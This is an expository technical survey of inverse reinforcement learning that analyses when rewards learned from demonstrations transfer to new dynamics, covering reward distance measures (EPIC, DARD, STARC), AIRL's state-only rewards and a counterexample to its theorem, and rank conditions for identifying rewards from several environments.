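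*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a better measure called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which ignores shaping and scaling and compares rewards without training any policies. In one experiment, learned rewards with a low EPIC distance from the true reward produced policies that performed well, even in a maze not used for learning. This is encouraging for transfer, but it concerns rewards already known to be close to the true one. IRL doesn't guarantee that closeness, because its rewards only have to fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

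EPIC ignores the dynamics, so it also compares rewards on physically impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that learned rewards are unreliable on these transitions because they never appear in the training data. It proposes the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which evaluates learned rewards only on transitions that are approximately possible. In simulations of multi-agent navigation and of a robot arm, DARD reflected the similarity of rewards better than EPIC did. For transfer, though, the comparison has to use transitions that are possible in the target environment, since it would give quite different results for rewards A and B on the slippery floor than on the exact one.

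Neither measure comes with a full guarantee about lost reward. According to Skalse and Abate, a low EPIC distance does limit the worst-case loss, but the work on DARD doesn't establish such a limit. They use a family of distances called STARC, for Standardised Reward Comparison, which is also the subject of *STARC* (2023). The calculation has three steps:

1. Replace each reward R with a standard version c(R), which is the same for all rewards that differ only by shaping and redistribution.
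2. Divide c(R) by its size, so that scaling no longer matters. Call the result s(R).
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

In the version they use for their theorems, c(R) is the smallest of the equivalent rewards, where size is the square root of the sum of squared values. The distance is

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖s(R₁) − s(R₂)‖

The distance between two rewards runs from 0 to 1. Two rewards at distance 0 rank all policies in the same order, and two nontrivial rewards at distance 1 rank them in opposite order. The distance is specific to an environment because shaping depends on the discount factor and redistribution depends on the dynamics. Rewards A and B are at distance 0 on the slippery floor and 1 on the exact floor.

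### From distance to lost reward

The STARC distance is useful because it limits the loss from both sides. Write J₁(π) for the value of policy π under R₁, and J₂(π) for its value under R₂. Suppose an agent switches from policy π₁ to policy π₂, which is at least as good according to R₂. Then the loss under R₁ satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

Here max J₁ and min J₁ are the values of the best and worst policies under R₁, and U is a constant that depends on the environment. Transfer loss is the special case in which R₁ is the true reward, R₂ is the learned reward, and π₁ and π₂ are the best policies for R₁ and R₂. A small distance between the two rewards in the target environment therefore guarantees that the transfer loss is small relative to the gap between max J₁ and min J₁ there.

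Skalse and Abate also prove a lower bound of the same form, with a smaller constant L in place of U. For any two rewards, some switch between policies looks acceptable under R₂ but loses at least the amount given by this bound under R₁. This may not be the switch from the best policy for R₁ to the best policy for R₂, so a large distance doesn't always mean a large transfer loss. For example, two rewards can have the same best policy but rank all the others differently.

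These limits have a geometric explanation. We can describe a policy by how often it makes each transition, counting later transitions for less. The policy's value is then the sum of these frequencies weighted by the rewards. Each reward defines a direction in the space of frequencies, and optimising it means going as far as possible in that direction. The STARC distance essentially measures the angle between two of these directions. When the angle is small, progress in one direction is mostly progress in the other.

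Theorem 53 uses this distance to strengthen Theorem 52. Under the same assumptions, every behaviour π that the model can produce satisfies

sup { d(R₁, R₂) : f(R₁) = f(R₂) = π } = 1

where f uses the source dynamics and d the target dynamics. The supremum, "sup", is the smallest number that no distance in the set exceeds. In other words, the rewards that explain the behaviour always include pairs that are opposites in the target environment, or as near to opposites as one likes. Theorem 55 is the same result for a change of discount factor, under the assumptions of Theorem 54.

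This holds no matter how similar the environments are. The proof starts from a reward that has no effect on behaviour in the source environment but does have an effect in the target. The observer can add any multiple of it to a reward that fits the observed behaviour, and the sum will fit too. In the target environment, the added reward dominates if the multiple is positive and large enough, and its opposite dominates if the multiple is negative and large enough. A smaller difference between the environments requires a larger multiple, like the +199 in the nearly exact grid.

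These worst-case results show that some rewards that fit the behaviour are misleading, but they don't show that an algorithm will choose one. Reward B is contrived, and an algorithm that prefers simple rewards would probably not choose it. Skalse and Abate accept that restrictions can help, but the restriction has to apply to both the true reward and the rewards the algorithm may return. A preference for simple rewards helps little if the true reward is complicated. With further assumptions, there are also guarantees for small changes in dynamics.

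### Shaping that survives new dynamics

Only some forms of the shaping that a learned reward can contain are safe under new dynamics. If the shaping remains a function of the next state, its terms cancel along every path, however probable the path was. The best policies then stay the same under any dynamics, as long as the discount factor is unchanged.

But many algorithms learn a reward that depends only on the state and the action. The shaping then has to be averaged over the next states, and the algorithm does this with the source dynamics:

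R(s, a) + γ E₁[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

E₁ is the average under the source dynamics and E₂ the average under the target dynamics. In the source environment the folded version is as harmless as the original. In the target environment, it adds an error of

γ (E₁[Φ(s′)] − E₂[Φ(s′)])

to every action. The reward still gives the agent credit for where the action used to lead.

Suppose that an attempt to merge succeeds 80% of the time in the source environment, and that a failed attempt leaves the car on the ramp. The drive ends one step after a successful merge. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potential be 50 on the freeway and zero both on the ramp and after the drive ends. Shaping that depends on the next state adds 45 when an attempt succeeds and nothing when it fails, then subtracts 50 one step after a success. The folded version adds the average, 0.8 × 45 = 36, for every attempt. The expected later deduction,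 after discounting, is 0.8 × 0.9 × 50 = 36, so the two cancel.

In heavier traffic, only 20% of attempts succeed. The folded reward still adds 36 for each attempt, but the expected deduction falls to 0.2 × 0.9 × 50 = 9. The car therefore gains 27 on average by trying, and if it fails, it can try again and collect another 36. This behaviour resembles that of the simulated cyclist that earned reward by riding in circles. Shaping that depends on the next state would have added 9 on average and later deducted the same amount.

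Folded shaping is much less contrived than reward B. The logarithm of an entropy-regularised demonstrator's policy is a reward that fits the behaviour perfectly, and it equals the true reward plus folded shaping.

When the randomness bonus is small, this reward is close to zero for the demonstrator's preferred actions and negative for all others. An agent that optimises it can gain little by doing anything other than copying the demonstrator in every state. On a wet road, it would brake where the demonstrator braked on a dry one, because the reward penalises braking earlier. This removes the reason for learning a reward instead of copying the policy.

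Requiring the reward to depend only on state and action rules out the slippery-floor trick. Rewards A and B have the same average for each action, so they become the same reward. Skalse and Abate note that Theorems 52 and 53 then no longer apply directly. But folded shaping is still possible, and the restriction assumes that the true reward also depends only on state and action. If the demonstrator cares about where it ends up, a reward for choosing "right" can be wrong when "right" leads somewhere else.

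### When the observer is wrong about the demonstrator's environment

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the source dynamics, but a related error arises when the observer is wrong about them. Suppose a driver brakes early because the road is icy. An observer who thinks the road is dry may conclude that the driver likes to go slowly, which explains the braking but mistakes the driver's goal.

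In the grid, suppose the demonstrator walks right on the exact floor because its true reward is A, but the observer believes the floor is slippery. Reward B then explains the behaviour perfectly, because walking right has the highest average reward under B on a slippery floor. But an agent that optimises B on the exact floor will walk left.

Theorem 62 in Skalse and Abate generalises this. Suppose the observer assumes dynamics T₁, the demonstrator faces T₂, and the receiving agent will face T₃. If T₁ and T₂ differ at all, the learned reward is not guaranteed to have the correct optimal policies under T₃, whatever T₃ is. The theorem makes the same assumption about redistribution as Theorem 52.

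Because T₁ and T₂ differ, T₃ must differ from at least one of them. If it differs from T₂, the demonstrator's behaviour doesn't contain enough information to determine what is best under T₃. If it differs from T₁, rewards that the observer considers equivalent lead to different best behaviour under T₃. No environment is therefore safe for the receiving agent, including the demonstrator's own and the one the observer assumed.

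Theorem 73 shows that the error can also be large. The observer can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 between the learned and the true reward, however close T₁ and T₂ are. A similar result holds for an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor. This matters in practice because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily, and it is often hard to infer the demonstrator's discount factor from behaviour alone.

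### A limit on the damage

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) reports a more encouraging result for a narrower problem. The learner has a model of its own dynamics but not of the demonstrator's. It fits a state-only reward in its own environment by searching for the most random policy that visits each state as often as the demonstrator did.

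They compare two versions of this learner. One receives demonstrations from an expert who acts in the learner's environment, and the other from an expert with the same goal but different dynamics. The difference in true reward between the resulting policies is at most

γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · D

Here |R|max is the largest absolute value of the true reward. D measures the mismatch between the two sets of next-state probabilities. It is the sum of their absolute differences for the state and action where that sum is largest. The limit is tight, meaning no smaller one holds in general.

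The limit shrinks to zero as the environments become more alike, but it is useful only when they differ slightly. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the limit is 90 × D, while the returns of any two policies can differ by at most 20. The limit is therefore informative only if D is below about 0.22, equivalent to moving about 11% of the probability from some next states to others. With γ = 0.99, that threshold falls to about 1%. For the slippery and exact floors, D is 4/3, which is too large for the limit to be informative.

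This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorems, which cover every reward that fits the behaviour, including the extreme ones. Viano and colleagues consider one way of fitting a reward, and they fit it in the environment where the learner will act. They also measure only the extra loss the mismatch causes, compared with a learner who has demonstrations from the right environment.

A learner may be unable to match the behaviour it is shown. For example, an agent on a slippery floor can't visit the same states as often as one that walks in a perfectly straight line. Viano and colleagues give a condition for checking whether any policy can match the demonstrator's state visits, and they assume the condition holds when they develop their method.

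The method treats the demonstrator's dynamics as a disturbed version of the learner's. The learner trains against an imaginary opponent that can mix other dynamics into the learner's, up to a share of 1 − α, and tries to match how often the demonstrator visits each state under the worst mixture. The designer has to choose α without knowing how different the demonstrator's environment was. In experiments with finite and continuous problems, this learner performed more consistently than the standard one when the dynamics didn't match.

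Other researchers first estimate the demonstrator's dynamics from the demonstrations or from additional information, then apply ordinary IRL. Viano and colleagues point out that any such estimate will contain some error, and that their method can be combined with this approach. Their limit also shows how accurate a simulator of the demonstrator's environment needs to be. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, it guarantees an extra loss below 1 only if the simulator's error, D, is below about 0.011.

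## Does making the reward depend only on the state solve the problem?

Shaping folded into a learned reward misleads a receiving agent because it credits actions for where they led in the source environment. A state-only reward, which depends on the current state but not on the action or the next state, can't credit an action directly. The receiving agent must work out which actions lead to good states, which it can do under any dynamics. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built this restriction into adversarial IRL (AIRL) and offered a proof that the resulting reward transfers to any dynamics. The proof works when outcomes are deterministic but has a gap when they are random. A state-only reward also can't fully represent a true reward that depends on actions.

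### How adversarial IRL learns a reward

In AIRL, a network called the discriminator looks at a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the demonstrator and not from the learner's policy. The policy tries to make the two impossible to tell apart. The discriminator has a fixed form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) )

Here π is the learner's current policy, and f is a function that the algorithm adjusts. One round of training has four steps:

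1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust f so that D separates these records from the demonstrator's as well as possible.
3. Compute the reward log D − log(1 − D) for each state and action.
4. Improve the policy on this reward.

Putting the formula for D into step 3 gives

log D(s, a) − log(1 − D(s, a)) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

The policy therefore maximises f plus the randomness bonus of an entropy-regularised agent, which means that f serves as the reward.

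Suppose that in some state the demonstrator brakes 60% of the time and the learner 30%, and both visit the state equally often. Braking there is twice as likely to come from the demonstrator as from the learner, so D is 2/3 and the reward for braking is log 2, or about 0.69. This reward leads the learner to brake more often. Once it also brakes 60% of the time, D is 1/2, the reward is zero, and the learner has no reason to change further.

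An older method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), uses a discriminator without this structure. At the end of training its output is 1/2 for every state and action, so it contains nothing a new agent could learn from. AIRL's discriminator also ends at 1/2, but f survives. If D is 1/2, then exp f(s, a) must equal the demonstrator's probability of taking the action, so

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

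where π_E is the demonstrator's policy and the randomness bonus has weight 1. The difference Q − V is called the advantage. It measures how good an action is compared with the agent's prospects in that state.

This is the same reward that made a driver on a wet road brake at the same point where the demonstrator had braked on a dry one. Fu and colleagues found that it often just encouraged new agents to mimic the demonstrator, even when the environment had changed enough that mimicry no longer worked.

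### Separating the reward from the shaping

Their remedy is to split f into two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the reward to be transferred. The function h is a potential, which the algorithm learns at the same time and a designer can discard afterwards. Since f has to match the advantage, which contains shaping, h is included to represent that shaping so that g doesn't have to. Splitting f into g and h isn't enough by itself, because if g could also depend on the action, it could absorb the whole advantage while h stayed at zero. The algorithm therefore makes g depend only on the state.

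With deterministic dynamics and a state-only true reward r(s), it is possible to check that each part ends up in the right place. The advantage is then r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), and f must match it on every possible step:

g(s) − h(s) + γh(s′) = r(s) − V(s) + γV(s′)

Collecting the terms for each state gives

[g(s) − h(s)] − [r(s) − V(s)] = γ[V(s′) − h(s′)]

The left side depends only on s. If the agent can go from s to either of two next states, the right side must therefore be the same for both. When chains of such pairs connect all the states, V and h differ by the same constant everywhere. Writing h = V + c, we get g = r + (1 − γ)c, so g is the true reward plus a harmless constant. (If a task can end early, the designer has to keep paying the constant after the end, or the agent may gain by prolonging the task or cutting it short.)

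### The two theorems

Fu and colleagues call a reward "disentangled" with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same best policy as the true reward under all of them. Their theorems about when this holds for every possible dynamics assume that the source environment is "decomposable", meaning that every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state, which may be one of the two. If A is linked to B and B to C, then A is also linked to C. Decomposability is easy to satisfy. For example, it holds in any environment where the agent can get from any state to any other and can also stay where it is.

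By Theorem 5.1, if the true reward and the learned reward both depend only on the state, the source environment meets the linking condition, and the learned reward produces the demonstrator's policy in that environment, then the learned reward equals the true one up to a constant. It is therefore disentangled with respect to all dynamics.

Conversely, a reward that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics must be state-only (Theorem 5.2). In the proof's example, an agent in state S can take action a, which leads to state A, or action b, which leads to state B, and it then returns to S. The true reward is +1 in A and −1 in B. A reward of +1 for choosing a and −1 for choosing b produces the same behaviour. If the destinations are swapped, the action-based reward still makes the agent choose a, which now leads to B, so the agent receives a true reward of −1 on every round.

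Theorem 5.2 is too broad as stated, because potential shaping that depends on the next state is safe under any dynamics but isn't state-only. Its conclusion is correct for rewards that depend only on the state and action. This is because, in an environment where all actions lead to the same next state, a state-only true reward makes the agent indifferent between them, but any difference between actions in the learned reward would make it prefer some to others.

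### A two-state counterexample

Theorem 5.1 has a more serious problem. An example is an environment with two states, 0 and 1, where every action leads to state 0 with probability 0.75 and to state 1 with probability 0.25. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. The learned reward is its negative, −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0.

Actions make no difference here, so an entropy-regularised demonstrator chooses all actions equally often under either reward. Both rewards are state-only, and the linking condition holds because both states can follow state 0. According to Theorem 5.1, the two rewards should therefore differ only by a constant, but one is the opposite of the other.

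Suppose the target environment has one action that leads to state 0 and another that leads to state 1. Starting from state 0 with γ = 0.9, the best policy moves to state 1, stays there and earns 9. An agent with the learned reward stays in state 0 and earns nothing, so the transfer loss is 9, the largest possible from that starting point.

The error in the proof is easy to locate. If two state-only rewards r and r′ produce the same policy, then for some function f of the state,

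r′(s) − r(s) = γE[f(s′)] − f(s)

for every action. (This f is a potential, not the f in the discriminator.) Fu and colleagues infer that f must be the same in all the states that can follow s. But the equation only involves the average of f over those states. In the two-state case with γ = 0.9, f is 4.5 in state 0 and 6.5 in state 1. Its average over next states is 0.75 × 4.5 + 0.25 × 6.5 = 5 for every action, and the equation gives a difference of 4.5 − 4.5 = 0 in state 0 and 4.5 − 6.5 = −2 in state 1, as it should. With deterministic dynamics each action has only one next state, so the average is just the value of f there and the inference is valid.

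### How much control the demonstrator needs

The demonstrator in the two-state case has no control over anything, so its behaviour reveals nothing about its reward. The same kind of ambiguity can remain even when a demonstrator has partial control.

A robot works in a building with a basement, two upper floors and a faulty lift. Pressing "down" always takes the robot to the basement, and pressing "up" takes it to floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability. The true reward is 0 in the basement, 3 on floor 1 and −1 on floor 2. With γ = 0.9 and a randomness bonus of weight 1, the robot presses "up" about 71% of the time. It would do the same if the rewards for the two upper floors were reversed, because their average would still be 1. All three states are linked, so the linking condition holds again. In a building with a working lift, a robot with the reversed reward would go to floor 2 and stay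 there. Starting from the basement, it would earn a discounted total of −9 under the true reward, instead of 27.

The condition that is really needed follows from the equation above. Because the equation holds for every action, the average of f over next states must be the same for any two actions a and b in the same state:

E_a[f(s′)] = E_b[f(s′)]

Each pair of actions puts one constraint on f, and a constant f always satisfies them all. The state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when no other f does, because any other f would give a second reward that fits the behaviour equally well. With n states, the pairs of actions must therefore give n − 1 independent constraints, which is a rank condition on the differences between the actions' next-state probabilities. The reward is not identifiable in the two-state environment, which has none of the one constraint required, or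 in the faulty lift, which has only one of the two required.

Barely meeting the condition may not help much in practice. Suppose the lift had a second "up" button that led to floor 1 with 51% probability and to floor 2 with 49%. A demonstrator that preferred floor 1 would press this button about 4% more often than the first, and one that preferred floor 2 would press it about 4% less often. In principle, this difference reveals which floor the demonstrator prefers, but an observer would need a great many demonstrations to detect it.

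### A rank condition that is too weak

Other researchers have also questioned the linking condition. In *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Zhang, Liu and colleagues credit Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) with conditions for recovering state-only rewards, and propose their own. They give an example with three states. From the middle state, the agent stays put or moves to either outer state, each with probability 1/3, and it can never leave an outer state. All three states are linked through the middle one, yet AIRL can't recover a reward that transfers.

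Their replacement condition uses a matrix P, which contains the probability of moving from each state to each other state when the demonstrator follows its best policy. The condition is

rank(P − I) = n − 1

where I is the identity matrix. The three-state example fails it, because the rank is 1 and should be 2. But the two-state counterexample passes. There, P − I has the rows (−0.25, 0.25) and (0.75, −0.75). The second is −3 times the first, so the rank is 1, exactly as required. The faulty lift passes too.

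Comparisons between actions reveal the reward, but P averages over the demonstrator's actions. The proof then solves the averaged equation as if its left side, the difference between the two rewards, were already zero. This makes f constant, but it assumes most of what the proof was supposed to show.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this argument to large environments with unknown dynamics. They treat the transition probabilities as random and prove that P − I has the required rank with high probability. In simulations with 900 and 2,500 states, exactly one singular value was zero and the others were close to 1, so the matrix was not close to losing further rank. They conclude that AIRL's framework does not cause poor transfer and look for the cause in the training algorithm.

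The condition is too weak to support that conclusion, though the conclusion may still hold in environments that really are random. If every state has several actions with unrelated random outcomes, those actions will almost certainly constrain f enough. Real environments have more structure, and a demonstrator may be unable to reach one state without the risk of landing in another.

### The original experiments

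Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL in environments of this kind, each with 16 states, 4 actions and random transition probabilities. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each action it took in state 0. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward up to a constant. With a reward that could also depend on actions, it recovered a shaped advantage. They then drew new transition probabilities and computed the best policy for each learned reward. The policy for the state-only reward was optimal, while the policy for the other reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

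The stricter condition explains this success. Four actions give three independent comparisons in each state, or 48 constraints in total. The environment requires only 15 independent constraints, and random probabilities almost always provide them.

The second test was a maze in which a point had to reach a goal on the other side of a wall. The way around the wall was on the left during the demonstrations and on the right in the target environment. Only AIRL with a state-only reward reached the goal consistently. Rewards that depended on actions encouraged the new agent to take the old path, which was now blocked.

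The third test changed the agent's body. The demonstrator was a simulated four-legged "ant" that ran forward with its body turned sideways. In the target environment, the ant's two front legs were shrunk and disabled. It had to turn to face forward and crawl with its hind legs, so the old gait no longer worked. A new agent trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to do this and scored 130.3, averaged over five runs. An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5. A policy copied with GAIL, which had been nearly optimal for the healthy ant, scored −58.8 and didn't move forward.

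This was good evidence that a learned reward can succeed where a copied policy fails, but the transfer was far from perfect. The agent scored about 185 lower than it did when trained on the true reward.

A state-only reward was not enough by itself. Fu and colleagues tested a version of guided cost learning that compares whole paths instead of single steps. It scored −44.8 on the disabled ant when its reward could depend on actions and −43.4 when it couldn't. The method had trouble learning even the original task, so there was little to transfer.

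Two details of the setup probably helped AIRL. In the maze and ant tests, its reward term was a linear function, which left less room for odd values in unfamiliar states than a neural network would have. The discriminator also trained on samples from the previous 20 rounds, not just the latest policy. Fu and colleagues included the older samples because a reward can lose the guidance it gave to earlier policies.

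### When the true reward depends on actions

A state-only reward can penalize effort, hard braking or rough handling only through their effects on the state. Theorem 5.1 assumes that the true reward contains no direct penalties of this kind. That assumption is false for many simulated robots, whose true reward includes a penalty for large forces.

Restricting the reward to the state can hurt performance even without transfer. In HalfCheetah, a simulated runner with a penalty on effort, Fu and colleagues' AIRL scored 1839.8 when its reward could depend on actions and 891.9 when it couldn't, compared with 1811.2 for the demonstrator. On a swimming task, the restriction made almost no difference, lowering the score from 139.1 to 136.4.

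Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a larger effect. On HalfCheetah, their state-only version scored 121 and the unrestricted one 1826. They also repeated the maze and ant transfers. On the disabled ant, AIRL scored 175.5 with a state-only reward and 46.1 with one that could depend on actions, compared with 432.7 for training on the true reward. So the restriction helped transfer in their experiments too. But the ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps, which they attributed to the lack of a penalty on large forces.

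Their own method, EAIRL, lets the reward depend on actions and scored 348.4 on the same test. In the maze, where scores closer to zero are better, it scored −7.0, against −8.1 for state-only AIRL, −19.3 for the unrestricted version and −5.0 for training on the true reward. EAIRL replaces the free potential h with an estimate of empowerment, a measure of how much the agent's actions influence which state comes next. It also uses empowerment in training to keep the policy from fitting the demonstrations too closely.

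The results of Qureshi and colleagues don't quite establish their conclusion that a reward needs to depend on actions, because letting AIRL's reward depend on actions, with no other change, made transfer much worse. The improvement they found must have come from empowerment, or from combining it with action dependence. Their method also doesn't guarantee transfer. With deterministic dynamics, if f still matched the advantage at the end of training, the learned reward would have shaping folded into it, with potential equal to V minus the empowerment estimate. That shaping is harmless only if V and the empowerment estimate happen to be similar or the target environment doesn't expose the difference.

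Adding the agent's last action to the description of the state turns a penalty on effort into a state-only reward, but it usually breaks the linking condition, which the guarantee depends on. On the exact wrap-around floor, for instance, an agent that has just arrived in a cell by moving right can only have come from the cell to its left. States reached from different cells are therefore never linked, and the demonstrations can no longer distinguish the true reward from folded shaping.

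### Later attempts and rival methods

*f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) learns a state-only reward by comparing how often the demonstrator and the learner visit each state, rather than which actions they choose. The method trains a policy on the current reward, estimates the ratio between the two sets of visits, and raises the reward along paths through states that the demonstrator visits more often than the learner does. It repeats these steps until the visits match. Because the reward depends only on the state from the start, the method doesn't have to learn a separate potential.

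In Ni and colleagues' version of the disabled-ant test, f-IRL scored 141.1. Standard maximum-entropy IRL, also with a state-only reward, scored slightly higher at 145.5. The comparison with AIRL is less informative than it looks, because Ni and colleagues couldn't reproduce the score that Fu and colleagues had reported and printed the original 130.3 instead. Their table also lists −29.9 for the copied policy, but that is Fu and colleagues' score for the maze, and the ant score was −58.8.

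The table below leaves out the higher f-IRL score of 232.5 from the appendix. That score comes from the best single run with up to 50 demonstrations, so it isn't comparable with the averages.

| Study | Method | Reward depends on | Score on disabled ant | Training on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | AIRL | State | 130.3 | 315.5 |
| Fu and colleagues | Guided cost learning | State | −43.4 | 315.5 |
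| Fu and colleagues | Copied policy | – | −58.8 | 315.5 |
| Qureshi and colleagues | AIRL | State | 175.5 | 432.7 |
| Qureshi and colleagues | AIRL | State and action | 46.1 | 432.7 |
| Qureshi and colleagues | EAIRL | State and action | 348.4 | 432.7 |
| Ni and colleagues | f-IRL | State | 141.1 | 315.5 |
| Ni and colleagues | Maximum-entropy IRL | State | 145.5 | 315.5 |

The state-only methods that worked earned between 41% and 46% of the score from training on the true reward. The similar scores of three different algorithms suggest a shared limitation, plausibly the missing penalty on effort.

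f-IRL relies on Theorem 5.1 for theoretical support, so it has the same gap when outcomes are random. But Ni and colleagues identify another weakness in AIRL. Its training steps match those of maximum-entropy IRL only once the learner behaves like the demonstrator. Before that, they may push the reward in a somewhat different direction. In ordinary imitation tasks, their AIRL agents achieved at most 19% of the demonstrator's return, even after what they call "tremendous tuning".

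Venuto, Precup and colleagues (2020), in *oIRL*, used altered ants to test a version of AIRL that divides a task into parts and learns a reward for each. They moved the trained policies to the new bodies without retraining them, so the scores are weak evidence about the learned rewards. The scores varied widely with the alteration. AIRL's policy scored 134.3 on an ant with one shortened leg, but −11.6 on an ant whose legs were twice as long. Training on the true reward gave 335.4 and 142.9, respectively.

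### The training algorithm matters too

AIRL needs a reinforcement learning algorithm to improve its policy in each round, and the receiving agent needs one to learn from the finished reward. Both 2024 papers on the rank condition compared two common choices. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) learns only from the policy's latest behaviour. Soft actor-critic (SAC) reuses old experience, so it needs less new experience, and adds a bonus to the reward for acting randomly.

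The experimenters tried all four combinations of PPO and SAC for learning the reward and training the receiving agent. They tested each on five transfers: three between mazes with different walls, one to an ant with disabled legs, and one to an ant with legs twice as long. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly, whichever algorithm the receiving agent used. Learning the reward with PPO and training the receiving agent with SAC worked best in all five transfers, and came close to training on the true reward. Using PPO for both did well in the simplest maze but fell behind elsewhere, even though the rewards were also learned with PPO. Some transfers may therefore go badly because the receiving agent hasn't learned to exploit a good reward, rather than because the reward is bad.

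The two papers give different reasons why SAC spoils the reward. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to the randomness bonus. They derive an extra term in the learned reward that depends on the demonstrator's policy, and therefore on the source dynamics. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou attribute it to the reuse of old experience, which makes the policy updates noisier and so disturbs the reward learned alongside the policy.

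The first explanation is hard to reconcile with AIRL's theory, which assumes a randomness bonus, and with the original experiments, which used one. Neither paper separates the two causes, because SAC differs from PPO in both its randomness bonus and its reuse of old experience. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried an algorithm that reuses old experience without a randomness bonus, but it failed to imitate the demonstrator, so it couldn't settle the question.

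These results may help explain why Ni and colleagues couldn't reproduce AIRL's score. They had replaced the original training algorithm, which like PPO learns only from recent behaviour, with SAC. The switch can't be the only reason, because Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that AIRL imitated demonstrators better with SAC than with PPO once they updated the policy several times for each discriminator update. Ni and colleagues alternated single updates, and their agents barely learned to imitate.

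## In how many environments must the demonstrator be seen?

Restricting the reward to the state helps only if the true reward depends on nothing else. An observer can instead leave the reward unrestricted and watch the demonstrator under more than one set of dynamics. In theory, two environments are often enough to determine the true reward up to a constant, and the learned reward then works under any dynamics. With a limited number of demonstrations, however, the observer can still learn the exact opposite of the true reward from two environments that meet the theory's conditions.

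### What a second environment rules out

In a single environment, an entropy-regularised demonstrator's behaviour can't reveal folded shaping, which averages a potential over the next states. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) counts how many numbers this leaves undetermined when the reward depends on the state and action. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers. The policy provides only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining n are the values of the states, which the policy doesn't restrict.

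A second environment has different next states, so its folded shaping is different too. A change to the reward goes undetected in both environments only if it is folded shaping in both. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the true reward cannot be identified when shaping with one potential in the first environment gives the same reward as shaping with another potential in the second.

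Suppose a robot works in a building with two rooms, 0 and 1, and has two buttons. In the first building, button A keeps it in its room and button B moves it to the other one. In the second building, someone has swapped the wires. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 in room 1 and zero in room 0, shaping for the first building adds these amounts to the reward:

| Room | Button | Added reward | Effect in first building | Effect in second building |
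|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0 | Stay | Move |
| 0 | B | +9 | Move | Stay |
| 1 | A | −1 | Stay | Move |
| 1 | B | −10 | Move | Stay |

In the first building, a robot that presses B in room 0 gains 9. It then loses 1 at every step it spends in room 1, or 10 if it goes straight back. Either way, the loss comes to 9 after discounting and cancels the gain, so the additions make no difference. In the second building, pressing B in room 0 keeps the robot there and gives it 9 at every step. A robot with the altered reward would have a much stronger incentive to stay in room 0, so an observer who watches the demonstrator in both buildings can tell whether its reward includes the addition. The same is true of every other potential except a constant, which can't be detected in either building.

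### The rank condition

In general, a change is invisible in both environments if there are functions V₁ and V₂ for which

V₁(s) − γ₁E₁[V₁(s′)] = V₂(s) − γ₂E₂[V₂(s′)]

for every state and action. Constant functions always solve these equations. Cao and colleagues call two environments "value-distinguishing" if there are no other solutions, and they prove that the demonstrator's policies in two such environments determine the reward up to a constant.

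This definition is awkward to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. For each action, write the next-state probabilities as a matrix, T₁ in the first environment and T₂ in the second. Put I − γ₁T₁ and I − γ₂T₂ side by side, and stack the results for all the actions. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

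rank [ I − γ₁T₁   I − γ₂T₂ ] = 2n − 1

The matrix has 2n columns, but its rank can be at most 2n − 1 because the constant solution always exists. For the two buildings, the matrix has the required rank of 3.

The condition is often easy to meet. Rolland and colleagues tried 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. The condition also held for two versions of a 100-cell grid that differed only in how often a random move replaced the chosen one (40% and 20% of the time).

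The two environments can even have the same dynamics if the demonstrators differ in patience. The condition is then the same one that a single environment must meet to reveal a state-only reward. The faulty lift does not meet this condition, so watching a patient and an impatient robot use it would not reveal which upper floor they prefer.

Some transfers don't require recovering the reward up to a constant. But Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in 2023 that this is necessary if the reward must transfer without loss to every small variation of some set of dynamics.

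### What no number of environments reveals

Sometimes the condition fails no matter how many environments the observer adds. Rolland and colleagues prove that this happens whenever part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the agent and the rest of the state. For example, a bonus for every sunny day doesn't change how a driver should drive, because the driver can't affect the weather, so the observer can't tell from demonstrations on any road whether the reward includes that bonus.

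This gap does no harm if the receiving agent can't influence the weather either, so Rolland and colleagues also give a weaker condition for transfer to one particular third environment. Any reward that fits the demonstrator in the first two environments works in the third if and only if watching the demonstrator there as well would reveal nothing new about the reward. This means that adding the third environment's equations must raise the rank by exactly n, which is just enough to determine the n new state values. The 2023 result still holds despite the gap, because the small variations it covers include some in which actions do affect the weather.

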